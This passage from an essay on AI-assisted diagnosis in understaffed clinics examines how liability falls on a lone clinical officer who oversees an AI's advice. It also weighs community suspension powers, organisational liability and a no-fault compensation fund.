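All of these are good reasons to keep a clinical officer involved, and none requires her to recognise every wrong diagnosis. A law could define competence by the tasks it gives her. She could be responsible for examining the patient, entering accurate notes, checking for pregnancy, allergies and obvious danger signs, obtaining consent, and referring patients who get worse. Somebody else would have to be responsible for whether the AI's advice on a rare disease was sound. Her role would be close to the limited one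 Price recommends.

### How blame reaches a lone worker

Rules written for specialists can instead make her responsible for everything. Suppose she accepts a plausible but wrong diagnosis for the man with numb feet, and he loses the ability to walk. The supplier's instructions describe the output as advice. The clinic's policy gives her the final decision because a rule requires a human to make it. The record shows her name and when she acknowledged the recommendation. An inquiry that asks only who made the decision will conclude that she did, without considering whether she could have known the diagnosis was wrong.

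A court might compare the clinical officer with a reasonably competent member of her profession, as many legal systems do. By that standard, she may escape liability because most clinical officers would have accepted the diagnosis too. But the supplier and clinic would then argue that the decision was hers, and the patient might unfairly receive no compensation. If the court instead compared her with a specialist, because the clinic had named her as its competent overseer, she could unfairly be held liable for lacking knowledge that nobody had taught her.

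An officer can also get into trouble for disagreeing with the software. Toro-Tobon observes that a doctor who overrides an AI's cancer warning risks liability for the delay if the warning proves correct. Such mistakes are easy to find because the record shows that the officer saw a warning and dismissed it. An officer who followed wrong advice can at least argue that she did what the approved system recommended.

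This difference can affect her decisions even if her skill stays the same. Let p be the probability, in her judgement, that the advice is wrong. Let A be the penalty she expects for following wrong advice and B the penalty for overriding right advice. If she thought only of her own risk, she would override when p × A exceeded (1 − p) × B, which gives:

override if p > B ÷ (A + B)

| Penalty for wrongly overriding, compared with wrongly following | How likely she must think it is that the advice is wrong |
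|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times as large | 80% |

If the penalty for wrongly overriding advice were four times the penalty for wrongly following it, an officer who was 70% sure the advice was wrong would still follow it. This would look like automation bias, but more training would not help, because she already thought the advice was probably wrong. Reversing the penalties would make her override advice she thought was probably right. Most officers also care about their patients, so the real effect is likely to be smaller than the formula implies, but it is still a reason not to punish staff every time a reasoned disagreement turns out badly.

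The military has the same problem. Reprimanding the officer in charge when a Patriot missile hit the F-18 might have made other officers more careful, but it would not have made the launchers easier to understand.

### Making organisations and communities responsible

In a 2026 Lancet article, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) introduces in *Who's really in the loop*, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving much of this responsibility elsewhere. They argue that human oversight in health care reassures more than it protects, because clinicians are too constrained to question the outputs properly and a single reviewer can miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. AI can then repeat existing inequalities on a much larger scale. They consider it unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, to expect a person to be continuously available to check outputs in poorer countries with very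 large patient loads.

One of their remedies is to treat AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, which suits a hospital team better than a lone officer with nobody else to discuss the case with. Their other two proposals are more relevant to places with few staff. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy AI to bear more of the liability.

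A community's power to suspend would work best against harms that people can see. Families in Telangana knew whether they owned a car, so they could have reported within weeks that the state was cancelling the wrong food cards. Medical errors are often harder to recognise. If an AI seriously harmed one in 1,000 patients at a clinic that treated 3,000 a year, it would harm about three a year, and relatives might blame the disease each time. A community would need the results of expert audits to use its power well.

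It would also need a quick way to restart a useful system after a false alarm, since people could also die while the system is suspended. A majority may not object to a system that harms a minority. In Myanmar, for example, hateful posts could go unreported in Facebook groups whose members agreed with them. Members of the minority would therefore need their own right to demand a review.

Holding organisations liable is simpler to justify, because they control most of the causes of an error that the clinical officer cannot detect. The developer chooses how to test the AI, and the clinic chooses how many patients she sees and whether anyone reviews her cases. Liability gives them a reason to improve testing, workloads and review. It also lets an injured patient claim from an organisation that has more money than the officer.

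Courts in poorer countries have taken some steps in this direction. India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to re-verify the cancelled food cards, so the burden no longer fell entirely on families. The Kenyan ruling in the case against Meta suggests that a company with headquarters abroad cannot count on avoiding local courts, though it did not decide whether Meta was liable.

Too much liability could drive useful products off the market. Penda's model cost about 4 cents per patient to run. If the AI injured one patient in every 100,000 visits and a court awarded $20,000 for each injury, compensation would cost 20 cents per visit, five times as much as running the model. A supplier might then leave the market, even if the AI prevented many more injuries than it caused. A public fund could compensate patients without requiring them to prove fault, then recover the money from any supplier or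 clinic that had been careless. The government would have to pay for and staff the fund, but the officer would no longer be the only person a patient could blame.
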